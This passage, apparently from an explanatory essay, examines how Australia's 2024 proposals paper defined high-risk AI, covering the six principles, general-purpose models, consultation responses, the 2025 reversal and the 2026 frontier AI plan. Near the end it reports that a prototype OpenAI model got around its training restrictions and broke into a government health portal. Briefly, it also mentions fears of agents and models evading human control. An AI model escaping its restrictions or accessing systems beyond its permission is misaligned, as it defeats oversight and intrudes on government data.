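# How Australia's September 2024 proposals paper defined high-risk AI

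## The proposals paper and what its definition was for

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten legal duties for organisations that build or use "high-risk" artificial intelligence. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources called these duties mandatory guardrails and set them out in a consultation document, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), subtitled a "proposals paper". Most of the duties, such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, have counterparts in other safety regimes. Deciding whom they should bind was harder, because Australia had no law written specifically for AI and so no legal category of risky AI to borrow. The department therefore drafted a definition, made up of six principles for judging uses of AI and a separate category for general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The definition never became law, and the government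 dropped the mandatory guardrails in December 2025.

### Where the paper came from

The paper was the second round of a consultation that began in 2023, roughly six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its January 2024 interim response to the first round, the government concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm. It also concluded that a vast number of AI uses, such as optimising parcel delivery, monitoring weather patterns and managing traffic flow, carry little risk and that it should leave them largely alone. The proposals built on both conclusions, so the government needed a definition to separate the AI that would get binding rules from the AI that wouldn't.

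The interim response also led the government to set up a temporary AI Expert Group to advise the department. Its members had backgrounds in law, ethics, technology and the values of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. The department wrote in its consultation notice that it had consulted this group when developing the guardrails. The paper was still the department's own, and also drew on earlier submissions and talks across government.

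Ed Husic, Minister for Industry and Science from June 2022 to May 2025, released the proposals paper on 5 September 2024. His media release, the department's *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024), made a commercial case as well as a protective one. He wanted AI to be used more widely and thought the public had to trust it first. Speaking to reporters that day, according to the department's transcript, *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, he called the guide to high-risk AI a "really important part" of the release. He gave hiring as a simple example, because AI had made decisions that discriminated by race, gender or age. He also said generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was "more likely to be high risk", and described AI that interacts with children as a high-risk area. None of the six principles mentions children, so a business would have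 had to reach the same conclusion through the more general principles about rights, health and safety.

### Inside the line and outside it

All ten guardrails would apply to AI that met the definition. An organisation would have to publish an accountability process, manage risks, protect its systems and govern its data, and test its models before release and monitor them afterwards. It would have to ensure that a human could intervene, tell people when AI was being used to make decisions about them or interact with them, and let those affected challenge the result. It would also have to share information with other organisations in the supply chain, keep records that outsiders could check, and undergo conformity assessments, which certify that an organisation has complied.

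None of these duties would apply to AI outside the definition. Privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and other existing laws would still apply to it, as they would to high-risk AI, and its makers could follow the Voluntary AI Safety Standard that Husic released on the same day. The department intended the guardrails to be more or less demanding depending on a system's risks and an organisation's role, but it proposed no middle tier with a few light duties for uses of AI.

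The proposed Australian labelling rules were part of the guardrails, so they applied only to systems the guardrails covered. The department noted that under the EU's AI Act and Canada's then-pending bill, rules on disclosing AI interactions and AI-generated content also applied to low-risk systems. When a reporter asked Husic whether he would make labelling compulsory across the board, he called the idea "tricky", because businesses in low-risk areas would ask why they had to label everything.

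Organisations themselves would have been the first to apply the definition. The department wrote the principles to help a company judge, from the intended and foreseeable uses of its system, whether the guardrails applied to it. Under the second guardrail, a company already covered would use the same principles to identify the risks it had to manage. A company that misread the principles at the first step might never reach the second, and much of the later argument about clarity is about this problem.

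The definition had two categories. The first covered AI whose uses are known or foreseeable. Its risk depends on context, since the same software may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The second covered general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, directly or inside other systems. The department treated these separately because nobody can foresee all their applications, and by the time a particular harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it.

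Duties under both categories would fall on developers and deployers. A developer is an organisation or person that designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service to customers or its own staff. A bank that buys a loan-assessment tool is a deployer, and the firm that trained the tool is a developer. One organisation can be both. The department wanted each guardrail to fall on whoever could best control the risk. That is often the developer, since a deployer that uses a model over the internet cannot inspect its training data or change how it works. The department had not decided how far a deployer could adapt a model before becoming a developer, and asked for views. End users would have no duties under the guardrails.

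### Which law would hold the definition

The department set out three options for turning the guardrails into law. The choice between them would have determined where in legislation the definition appeared and, in large part, who enforced it.

Parliament could amend the laws that already govern particular fields. The definition would then not sit in any single statute, and the department suggested that examples of high-risk uses might go into central guidance instead. The regulators who already administer each law would be the natural enforcers. A second option was framework legislation, which could set the definition once, with amendments to existing laws to give it effect. Existing regulators would again seem the natural enforcers, though they would work from a common text. The third option was a single AI Act covering the whole economy and containing both the definition and the duties.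 A single AI regulator would be an obvious choice to enforce such an Act, though not the only possible one. The department noted that the statute could also list high-risk settings under either the second or third option.

The first option suits general-purpose models poorly. A model that can draft contracts, write code and answer medical questions doesn't fall under any single sector's regulator, so amending laws field by field would tend to cover its uses rather than the model itself.

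Husic did not choose between the options. When asked about fines for non-compliance, he left the matter to the consultation and committed only to "some sort of enforceable framework". He also did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether the guardrails would bind overseas companies. The question mattered because developers outside Australia make most of the highly capable general-purpose models.

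The definition was a draft, open for consultation for four weeks, to 4 October 2024. The department asked seven questions about the definition alone, including whether to add or remove principles, whether a list of uses would be clearer, whether government should ban some uses outright, and whether the guardrails should apply to every GPAI model. The consultation drew at least 275 published submissions. The government has not published a final definition since then.

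### The reversal

Husic lost his ministry after the May 2025 election in a deal between Labor's factions. Within weeks he was arguing for the policy from the backbench. "I reckon we should have at least our own AI Act," he told a summit in June, according to InnovationAus' *Treasury hard heads holding back tech sector*, though he doubted it would come in that term of parliament.

In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, called for AI-specific laws to be "a last resort", citing AI's potential to boost the economy. Startup Daily (2025) reported that the advice had deepened a split among Labor MPs. Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, spoke of finding "an Australian approach". The commission also wanted the guardrails paused, and *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan* reported that the government agreed to this in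 December.

That agreement came with the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. Jose (2025), in *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules*, reported for Reuters that the government said it would rely on existing laws to manage emerging risks and leave each regulator to deal with harms in its own sector. Readers differed on whether this paused or ended the proposal. The law firm MinterEllison, in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, read it as meaning no standalone AI Act and no mandatory guardrails. The legal academics Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, wrote that the government had "officially abandoned" the proposal. According to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, the guardrails' own consultation page says the 2024 submissions helped form the plan that replaced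 the guardrails.

The government had another formal opportunity to address the definition when it responded to a Senate committee on adopting AI, whose November 2024 report included recommendations on how to define high-risk AI. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026. It answered the committee's first three recommendations in a single block, together with several others on different subjects, and did not accept or reject any of them individually. The government does not define high-risk AI anywhere in the response, adopt or reject the six principles, or choose between principles and a list. It calls its approach "practical and risk-based", but the risks it names are threats such as AI-enabled crime and abuse, and it sets no threshold for deciding which systems carry extra duties. It also describes a new AI Safety Institute, with $29.8 million over four years,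 which will test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators but will not be a regulator itself. On this evidence, the definition is better described as abandoned than paused.

The response is hard to reconcile with the proposals paper it set aside. In 2024 the department reported that its consultations had found the existing regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. In 2026 the same department coordinated a response that relies on Australia's "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks". Some of those laws had changed in between. For instance, from 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. This covers part of what the sixth guardrail would have required and applies without anyone having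 to decide whether the AI is high-risk, but it doesn't require testing, human oversight or a conformity assessment.

### Reasons and replies

Ayres gave his reasons in an interview with Four Corners, an investigative television programme, which ABC News (2026) reported in June. He thought existing legislation protected people well enough if regulators enforced it properly, and he doubted that an Act developed in 2026 would be "adequate to meet the challenges of 2027, let alone 2030". The second objection is a serious one for any technology statute, but it applies more to a fixed list of uses than to the department's draft definition, because the department preferred principles partly so that the definition could keep up with sudden advances in AI.

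Critics mostly attacked the first point. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, told the programme that Australian privacy law was "dangerously out of date" and had largely been drafted before the internet. Goldenfein and co-authors would have found the government's confidence in existing law more credible if the plan had dealt with a backlog of unfinished reform in privacy, consumer protection, copyright and automated government decisions. They added that more than 75% of Australians want AI regulation, and that the EU, South Korea, Japan, Brazil and China all have rules for AI-specific risks. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA condemns Government's opportunity first AI plan* went further and called for a human-rights-based law modelled on the EU's. The backlog seems the strongest of these objections because it applies even if the government is right to rely on existing laws,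 since those laws still need to be adequate.

"We blinked in the face of Donald Trump," Husic told Four Corners, arguing that Australia was already angering the US with its social media laws and chose to avoid another fight. Ayres denied that the Trump administration had influenced the decision, and pointed to the ban on social media for under-16s as proof that the government would regulate large technology companies. Husic's account of the cause remains disputed, since he was out of the ministry when the government made the decision and the Productivity Commission's advice could explain it without American pressure. The documents better support his description of the change as a "180-degree turn".

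By mid-2026 the government was talking about regulation again. In Middleton's *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (2026), Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and the digital economy, said that safety and opportunity were "fused" and that Australia would get both or neither. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) reported that in July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI to coordinate new national standards on matters including energy, copyright and labour rights. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that in November he promised mandatory safeguards and a safety regulator, this time with independent checks on frontier models, the most advanced systems.

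## The six principles for judging uses of AI

The department's September 2024 proposals paper set out six principles for deciding whether AI with foreseeable uses was high-risk, and so subject to safeguards. Principles (a) to (e) each name a kind of harm, and (f) is about how severe and widespread the harm would be.

The Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney made much of the detailed criticism of the principles' wording, in its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024). Ed Santow, who co-wrote the submission with three others, also sat on the expert group that advised the department. HTI liked the general approach but wanted to change the text of most of the principles.

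### (a) Human rights

Principle (a) covers the risk of harm to "rights recognised in Australian human rights law without justification", as well as Australia's obligations under international human rights law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources included these obligations because Australia has no federal charter of rights. Federal human rights statutes deal mostly with discrimination by age, disability, race or sex, so a principle based on them alone would have missed many other rights, such as the right to a fair trial. One of the department's examples was software that reviewed CVs and systematically discriminated against women applying for software engineering jobs.

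The words "without justification" introduce a proportionality test. Interfering with a right can be acceptable if it serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for that aim, and does enough public good to outweigh the harm to the person. The department mentioned public order, national security, and public health and safety as possible grounds. Courts and parliaments usually do this balancing, but here a company would do it for its own product, before it knew whether any of the guardrails applied. If the company found the interference justified, it could disregard the risk under principle (a). The University of Sydney's *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* called the phrase open to interpretation and asked for guidance on what counts as justified.

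HTI objected that the wording implies that every right can be limited, when some are absolute, such as freedom from slavery and torture. It also listed the right to life, which is less clear because the main treaty forbids only arbitrary killing. HTI thought proportionality was relevant to all the principles. It also wanted "human rights" defined as in the Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011, so that companies would have a settled list.

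That would partly meet a complaint from business. The Australian Financial Markets Association said in *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) that it "appears novel" to make firms assess the country's international human rights obligations with no domestic law in between. HTI's version would refer firms to a domestic law, the 2011 Act, but that Act defines rights by pointing to seven treaties, so firms would still end up reading much the same material.

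### (b) Health and safety

Principle (b) covers "physical or mental health or safety". The department cited public concern and expected the risks to change as companies build AI into everyday products. One of its examples was an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so clinicians undertreated their low oxygen. This can happen without anyone misusing the device, and clinicians have no obvious reason to doubt a normal reading.

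HTI asked for definitions of "health" and "safety", and wanted the principle to include financial loss and property damage. Under the department's wording, financial loss caused by an AI system would have to fall under another principle, most likely (c).

The technology industry wanted principle (b), on health and safety, to carry more weight. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) proposed that a system be high-risk only when it poses a "clear and imminent threat of harm". This test would leave the other principles with little effect. A biased CV filter harms people gradually and puts nobody in imminent danger. Social scoring that denies people services doesn't obviously meet the test either, although the association included it in its own list of high-risk uses.

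### (c) Legal and similarly significant effects

Principle (c) covers "adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects" on an individual. Australians' legal rights are spread across many statutes, including in employment and administrative law, and the department wanted one broad principle to cover them. It thought the principle mattered most where people can't reasonably opt out of a system, or where the system affects their access to essentials such as housing and finance. Its examples of "similarly significant effects" were access to health services and online recruitment with no human involved.

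The phrase comes from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The department kept the description of the effects but dropped the word "solely". A system that only advises a human decision-maker can therefore count under (c), which is sensible because people often follow a machine's advice, but it leaves open how much the AI has to contribute. AFMA wanted to exclude ancillary systems, such as those that prepare data or analyse documents for a credit score, even where the final credit decision is high-risk. Principle (c) doesn't settle whether these systems count, and a mistake in preparing the data can lead to an applicant being refused a loan, just as a mistake in the final decision can.

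HTI preferred the phrase "legal or similarly significant effect on an individual", which matches European law and wording the government had already agreed to put in the Privacy Act. Companies operating in both Australia and Europe would have one test to learn. But the change drops "adverse", so read literally it would cover a system that only makes decisions in people's favour.

HTI also couldn't see why defamation was the only legal wrong named. The department didn't mention defamation again when it explained (c). It may have had in mind chatbots that invent accusations about real people, but consumer, employment and social security rights, which HTI suggested as examples, seem more likely to come up in most businesses.

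### (d) Groups

Principle (d) covers "groups of individuals or collective rights of cultural groups". Earlier consultations had persuaded the department that AI can produce very unequal results for particular groups and entrench existing inequality, and it singled out First Nations people and harms related to gender. It gave no example under (d), but one from earlier in the paper fits. Developers have trained image generators on First Nations artworks without the artists' permission, and people have used these tools to make fake First Nations art, reportedly for sale online. An individual artist might have a claim under other laws. Principle (d) also covers the damage to a community's control over its own stories and cultural knowledge, which is harder to describe as a harm to any one person.

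HTI supported the principle and pointed out that discrimination law may not protect some of the groups at risk. It cited an investigation by the consumer group CHOICE, which found that an Airbnb algorithm was removing people it classified as sex workers, with no explanation or way to seek a review.

The department asked separately how the principles could better capture harms to First Nations people. HTI deferred to First Nations organisations on the wording. The University of Sydney said it hadn't had enough time to consult its Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander leaders, which is a fair criticism of a four-week consultation.

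### (e) Economy, society, environment and rule of law

Principle (e) covers harm to "the broader Australian economy, society, environment and rule of law". The department included it because a system that does little harm to any one person may still do a lot of harm to the country. Its environmental example was a badly designed system for automating environmental approvals. Most of its other examples were about elections and public debate, such as the cloned voice of President Biden that told Americans to skip a primary election.

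The principle lists the economy first, but the department barely explained what harm to it would mean. Its closest examples were AI-assisted scams and large-scale fraud. Under this principle, it didn't discuss when job losses, unstable markets or a few firms gaining too much power would count as economic harm. A bank using AI to trade, or an employer replacing staff with it, would have had to guess whether that use posed a risk to the economy.

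In its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Reserve Bank of Australia asked whether a model would be high-risk if it supplied one of many inputs to an economic forecast or a policy decision. A bad interest-rate decision could harm the economy, but one indicator among dozens, weighed by people, is unlikely to cause such a decision. AFMA wondered whether principle (e) would make every firm consider the water and energy that developers use to train large models.

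Others thought principle (e) covered too much. The National Environmental Law Association (NELA), in its *Submission on the Safe and Responsible AI for Australia*, proposed moving the environment into a separate principle. HTI instead wanted to add Australia's "liberal democratic system" to (e). That seems a small change, because most of the department's explanation of (e) was already about threats to democracy, although the principle didn't use the word.

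### (f) Severity and extent

Principle (f) is the "severity and extent" of the impacts in (a) to (e). It was meant to keep the guardrails from applying to lower-risk AI. The department suggested considering who would be harmed, how many people, how intense the harm would be, what consequences it would have, and whether it would fall more heavily on some groups. It also suggested considering how likely the harm was and how well any existing measures reduced it.

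Likelihood and existing measures appear only in the explanation of the principle. HTI and the University of Sydney both wanted likelihood in the principle itself. The omission matters because a definition that mentions only severity and extent gives no way to compare a remote chance of a death with a near-certainty of many small billing errors.

AFMA pointed out that every risk has some severity and some extent, even if both are tiny, so principle (f) as written doesn't exclude anything. It suggested moving (f) to the top and making it a clear test of materiality that risks under the other principles would have to meet.

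### Deciding without a threshold

Under the definition's opening words, "regard must be given" to the six principles. In ordinary legal usage, this means a decision-maker must consider each principle but can decide how much weight to give it. The AIIA asked whether a use is high-risk when it falls foul of one principle, several or all of them. The department would presumably have answered that nobody should count them, since it wanted organisations to consider the principles "as a whole". One very serious kind of harm could be enough, while slight risks of all five kinds of harm might not be. The department never specified how serious a harm had to be to make a use high-risk.

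AFMA worried that a firm could be fined for misjudging a complex system against such a wide range of harms, and that playing safe by treating nearly all AI as high-risk could be too expensive. Even so, it thought organisations were best placed to make the judgement. Ai Group, an employers' association, objected to having only two outcomes in its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), and pointed to Australia's graded fire danger ratings as a better way of communicating risk. Grades would make the consequences of a wrong answer less severe, though someone would still have to decide where each grade begins.

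In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Law Council of Australia saw merit in limiting AI-specific laws, for now, to high-risk and general-purpose uses. Defining those uses clearly matters more under that approach, because AI-specific rules would not cover any others. In *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the Law Society of New South Wales, which contributed to the Law Council's submission, proposed adding examples under each principle to help identify high-risk uses, partly because industries may measure an "adverse impact" differently.

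HTI would have replaced the six principles with a matrix of eight factors. Five are revised versions of (a) to (e), and another adds likelihood to (f). The two new factors are whether the system operates in a generally high-risk context, such as law enforcement, and whether it is likely to bring public benefits. HTI wanted to count benefits because human rights law already weighs competing interests. That is a good reason when deciding whether to ban something, but a weaker one here because the guardrails don't ban anything. The lives a cancer-screening tool may save are hardly a reason to excuse its maker from testing it. HTI's matrix also sets no threshold, so companies would weigh more factors and still not know what total counts as high.

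HTI's proposal on self-assessment is more convincing. HTI expected even conscientious organisations to make mistakes, and wanted an independent body, such as a regulator, to be able to confirm or change a company's assessment. Companies could apply voluntarily, and review could be compulsory in some areas, such as weapons. Voluntary review would help companies that were unsure of their assessment, but those that had decided in their own favour could avoid it by not applying. Compulsory review therefore matters more than HTI's short treatment of it suggests.

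### Counting safeguards that already exist

If organisations may count existing safeguards under principle (f), a system could be exempt from the guardrails because it already has some of them. Suppose an employer has tested its CV scanner for bias and has a recruiter read every rejected application. Testing and human oversight are both guardrails. The employer could reasonably conclude that the remaining risk is low and that the guardrails don't apply. It would then have no duty under them to keep the recruiter, record the tests or tell applicants about the AI. If it later dropped the recruiter, the scanner would become high-risk again, and perhaps only the employer would know.

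The University of Sydney asked whether the assessment concerned "inherent" risk or the risk left after mitigation. The department's explanation of (f) suggests the latter, which means the loophole exists. But the principle itself mentions only severity and extent, so a regulator could have insisted on assessing inherent risk. HTI's amendments would have favoured assessing the risk left after mitigation, because HTI wanted measures such as human oversight to count.

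One reason to count safeguards when judging risk is that a careful company and a careless one otherwise get the same label. But the department could have used the risk before safeguards to decide whether the guardrails applied, and the risk after safeguards to decide how demanding the guardrails should be. It already intended the duties to vary with the risk.

### The department's own cases

The department gave several borderline examples from workplaces. It was most certain about an automated service that scans CVs and determines whether someone is suitable for a job, which it said "would be" high-risk. Such a service can discriminate, which falls under (a) and (d), and can cut off access to work, which falls under (c). Under (f), one flawed filter may affect every applicant. The department relied on the service's potential to do these things and didn't mention safeguards. That fits the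 inherent-risk reading better than the department's own explanation of (f) does.

The department said automated rostering "could be" high-risk. A system that ignores caring duties might give a parent shifts they can't work, which would tend to hurt women more than men. The department made the example depend on whether the risk was likely to occur, although the principle doesn't mention likelihood. The same product might be high-risk at a warehouse with fixed shifts but not at a café where staff swap freely. A company that sells it to both would have to assess it for the warehouse as well, because it has to consider foreseeable uses.

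Worker monitoring "may" be high-risk when a system evaluates someone's performance, at a computer or on a factory floor, to make consequential decisions about their job. Principle (c) applies because of those decisions. Software that collects the same data but doesn't inform such decisions seems safer, though constant surveillance could still affect privacy, which (a) covers, and mental health, which (b) covers.

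The department said pre-filling payroll from existing attendance records is "unlikely" to be high-risk, but gave no reason. The answer isn't obvious, because an error could underpay a whole workforce. Wages are a legal entitlement, so principle (c) is relevant. If Parliament had added financial loss to (b), as HTI wanted, (b) would be relevant too. Payroll still falls outside the high-risk category mainly because of (f), since staff can usually spot a mistake on a payslip and the employer can repay them.

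Much the same facial recognition technology can be put to different uses. The department considered that unlocking your own phone with it isn't necessarily high-risk, because you choose to do it and can type a passcode if it fails. Shops use it to combat theft and anti-social behaviour. The department did not say whether this was high-risk, but listed what to consider: how the shop uses the results, how they affect people's rights and safety, and whether they lead to decisions with adverse legal effects.

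Applying the principles to the shop suggests that many such systems would be high-risk. Scanning everyone who walks in affects privacy, which falls under (a). The department cited research in which women with darker skin had the highest rates of misidentification, so (d) is also relevant. A false match could lead staff to accuse or remove an innocent customer, so (c) may apply too. Under (f), the extent is large, while the severity is low for most shoppers and high for the few the system misidentifies. The retailer's best argument would be that preventing theft and protecting staff justify the intrusion, and under the department's wording the retailer would be the first to judge whether they do. HTI offered an easier case, a supermarket that matches customers' faces to their social media profiles to record their shopping habits without permission. HTI thought this would likely be high-risk,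 and it's hard to find a public interest that would justify it.

### Defence and national security

The department proposed to treat defence and national security separately from civilian uses, as the US and the EU do. It did not say what rules, if any, would replace the guardrails there, and asked for views. HTI opposed a broad exemption for defence, national security or law enforcement agencies. It argued that they use AI for some of the most dangerous purposes, including intrusive surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that a general exemption would remove even basic duties to test systems and manage their risks. It proposed that agencies apply to an independent body for each exception, much as police apply for a warrant.

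HTI used the Work Health and Safety Act 2011 as its model. That Act applies to the military, but the Chief of the Defence Force can declare specific exemptions with a minister's approval. On overseas operations, for instance, the military doesn't have to report deaths and injuries immediately. This is good evidence that defence can operate under a general safety law with only narrow exemptions. It is weaker evidence for independent review, because the head of the organisation makes the exemptions and a minister approves them.

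## General-purpose models as a second category

The six principles are about uses of AI, so a company has to know how people will use its system before it can apply them. The maker of a large language model mostly doesn't know this, unlike the maker of a CV scanner, because the same model can write cover letters, software or phishing emails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources therefore proposed a second category of high-risk AI for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which would cover a model before anyone had decided how to use it.

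### Why the principles were not enough

The department's main concern was that prevention might come too late, because these models can cause harm quickly and on a large scale. Models trained with more data and computing power can also develop abilities their makers didn't anticipate. The department also worried about agents, AI that carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. In 2024 it described them as limited or at an early stage, and wrote that the likelihood and severity of losing control of them were still unclear. That uncertainty alone would have made principle (f) hard to apply, because (f) depends on severity and extent.

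Regulators of medicines, chemicals and food have faced similar uncertainty. The department pointed to the precautionary principle used in those fields, which lets a regulator act against a possible serious harm before the evidence is complete.

A general-purpose model could still be high-risk under the principles once somebody chose a use for it. If a hospital decided to triage emergency patients with a chatbot, it could foresee the risks reasonably well. The second category mattered most for the chatbot's developer, who might not know the hospital was using it.

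The guardrails didn't fit this category perfectly. Guardrail 2, on risk management, required organisations to identify "known or foreseeable risks" using the six principles, but general-purpose models were covered because their risks are unforeseeable. It also required ways of spotting new risks, and guardrail 4 required monitoring after release. These requirements would probably have been more useful for general-purpose models. The department asked whether the ten guardrails were enough for such models and how to adapt them.

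### How much the definition covers

The department adapted its definition of general-purpose AI (GPAI) from amendments to Canada's draft AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. To qualify, a model only has to be usable or adaptable "for a variety of purposes". The definition depends on what the technology can do, whatever its maker intended, and doesn't mention size, skill or danger. Elsewhere the department described these models as usable for "a wide range of purposes", but the definition requires only "a variety" and doesn't specify how many that is. The department's examples were GPT-n, DALL-E and Sora. DALL-E makes only images, so a model evidently didn't need to produce many kinds of output to qualify.

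The Reserve Bank of Australia thought the definition failed to separate GPAI from narrow AI, which the department defined as AI that can't be used for a broader range of problems "without being re-designed". The bank gave the example of a simple statistical tool, a logistic regression model, that classifies flowers. Someone could rework it to classify trees. If that counts as adapting the model, it might be general-purpose, but if it counts as redesigning the model, it is narrow. The bank suggested adding a section to define both terms, and warned that the existing wording could unintentionally cover low-risk uses.

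A court would probably not count identifying flowers and identifying trees as a variety of purposes. But a small language model that runs on a phone may summarise emails, translate menus and sort complaints, though perhaps not very well. It meets every part of the definition, which has no exemption for weak models. An image-recognition model that one team adapts to find weeds and another to find cracks in bridges seems to qualify too. So the definition covers small and mostly harmless models, and if the guardrails had applied to all of them, their developers would have had to undergo conformity assessments.

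The definition also made no exception for trivial uses of large models. Deployers would have had duties under both categories, and a café that used ChatGPT to write its menu was arguably a deployer. The department presumably didn't want to burden the café, since it intended the duties to vary with the risk.

### All such models, or only the advanced ones

The department was inconsistent about how many GPAI models it meant to cover. When it introduced the category, it wrote that this "relates only to advanced, highly-capable GPAI models", but eleven pages later it proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models. In the consultation questions, it asked whether the guardrails should apply to all GPAI models (question 6) and what should mark one as high-risk (question 7). Question 7 makes sense only if some GPAI models are not high-risk.

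The department described two foreign approaches, one of which was Canada's draft law. It treated every GPAI model alike, on the assumption that all are inherently high-risk. Its duties included measures on data, an assessment of reasonably foreseeable harms, a plain-language description, tests of whether safeguards work, and human oversight. The bill lapsed when Canada's parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

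The EU's AI Act sets minimum duties for all GPAI models and adds more for those that pose "systemic risk". Such a risk comes specifically from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect may be due to the model's reach, or to actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the supply chain. The department mentioned a model's complexity, test results and number of users as measures of its capability.

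Canada would have applied its full set of duties to the small model on a phone, while the EU would apply only its minimum set, assuming the model met the EU's definition. The department said it wanted to align with other jurisdictions, partly because most highly capable models come from overseas, but it couldn't align fully with both. Applying every guardrail to every GPAI model was closer to Canada's approach. Two tiers seem better suited to a definition this broad, since the developer of a weak model included by mistake would then have fewer duties. The department did invite views on applying only some of the guardrails to GPAI models.

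### The Senate committee's recommendation

In November 2024 the Senate committee on adopting AI recommended combining the principles with a non-exhaustive list of high-risk uses. Its third recommendation was that the list explicitly include general-purpose models, such as large language models. This would have made it clear that the models behind ChatGPT counted as high-risk. But the recommendation set no threshold, so it would have covered small models that run on phones too. It also put models on a list of uses, even though general-purpose models are hard to classify by use because nobody knows all their uses.

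The committee's own report contains a narrower category, frontier models. Its second chapter, the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, describes them as general-purpose systems whose capabilities, such as designing chemical weapons and evading human control, could severely threaten public safety and global security.

In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, two senators from the opposition Coalition, disagreed with the recommendation. They argued that sufficiently robust principles would already capture any high-risk use, which would make a list redundant, and they gave much the same answer for general-purpose models. That argument is reasonable for CV scanners but weaker for general-purpose models, because the department wrote the principles for intended and foreseeable uses, and making them more robust doesn't help with uses that nobody foresaw. The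 senators still called AI, and large language models especially, an unprecedented threat to Australians' cyber security and privacy.

### Training compute as a threshold

Question 7 listed several ways to decide which GPAI models were high-risk: the principles, technical capability, or advice from a scientific panel or government. The department suggested a technical capability threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 "FLOPS". The EU's Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used 10^26 for its reporting duties. Both figures refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

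The glossary in the department's paper defines FLOPS as floating point operations per second, which is a speed, but these thresholds count total operations. A cluster of chips performing 10^19 operations per second would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days. If the lower threshold were read literally as a speed, reaching it would require a computer a million times faster than that cluster, so it would cover no models. Specialists would have known what the department meant, but a law that copied the glossary would have needed correcting.

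Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Test results and user numbers come later, which is a disadvantage if a model can do harm during training.

Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms and training data let developers get more from the same number of operations, so models under any fixed threshold tend to become more capable over time. A threshold of 10^26 operations could therefore come to miss some very capable models, and eventually a threshold of 10^25 could too.

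Compute seems more useful for choosing which models a regulator should examine than for judging which are dangerous. A fairly low compute threshold would do little damage if crossing it only triggered a capability test.

### The plan of 10 November 2026

By mid-2026 the government was talking more about frontier AI than about general-purpose models. The law firm Maddocks described a two-tiered approach that distinguished everyday harms, such as those from automated decisions, from new frontier risks, such as autonomous systems with less human oversight. In July Albanese announced national standards for AI. ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that he expected to introduce legislation for them in early 2027. The Prime Minister's announcement, *AI in Australia's interests*, quoted Ayres as saying the standards would help ensure AI investments were "on Australia's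 terms".

A security breach prompted the November plan. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and broke into a government portal for health statistics. The Straits Times reported that the model breached a section hosting private files, and that OpenAI did not alert the government until September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. According to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, considered the effect on government systems minor but the access and the delay "completely unacceptable".

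The government commissioned a rapid review, and a parliamentary committee sent Albanese its early advice in October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

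On 10 November Albanese announced binding duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government defines these as developers of the most technologically advanced models. As White described the plan, companies would have to assess risks, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, allow independent evaluation of their models, publish safety frameworks and report incidents promptly. A new regulator would enforce the duties with help from the AI Safety Institute and could impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) added that the government had accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations, including one to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches.

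The plan is not yet law. The regulator needs legislation, and EconoTimes reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date for introducing it. The parliamentary committee has since delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

### Versatile models and frontier companies

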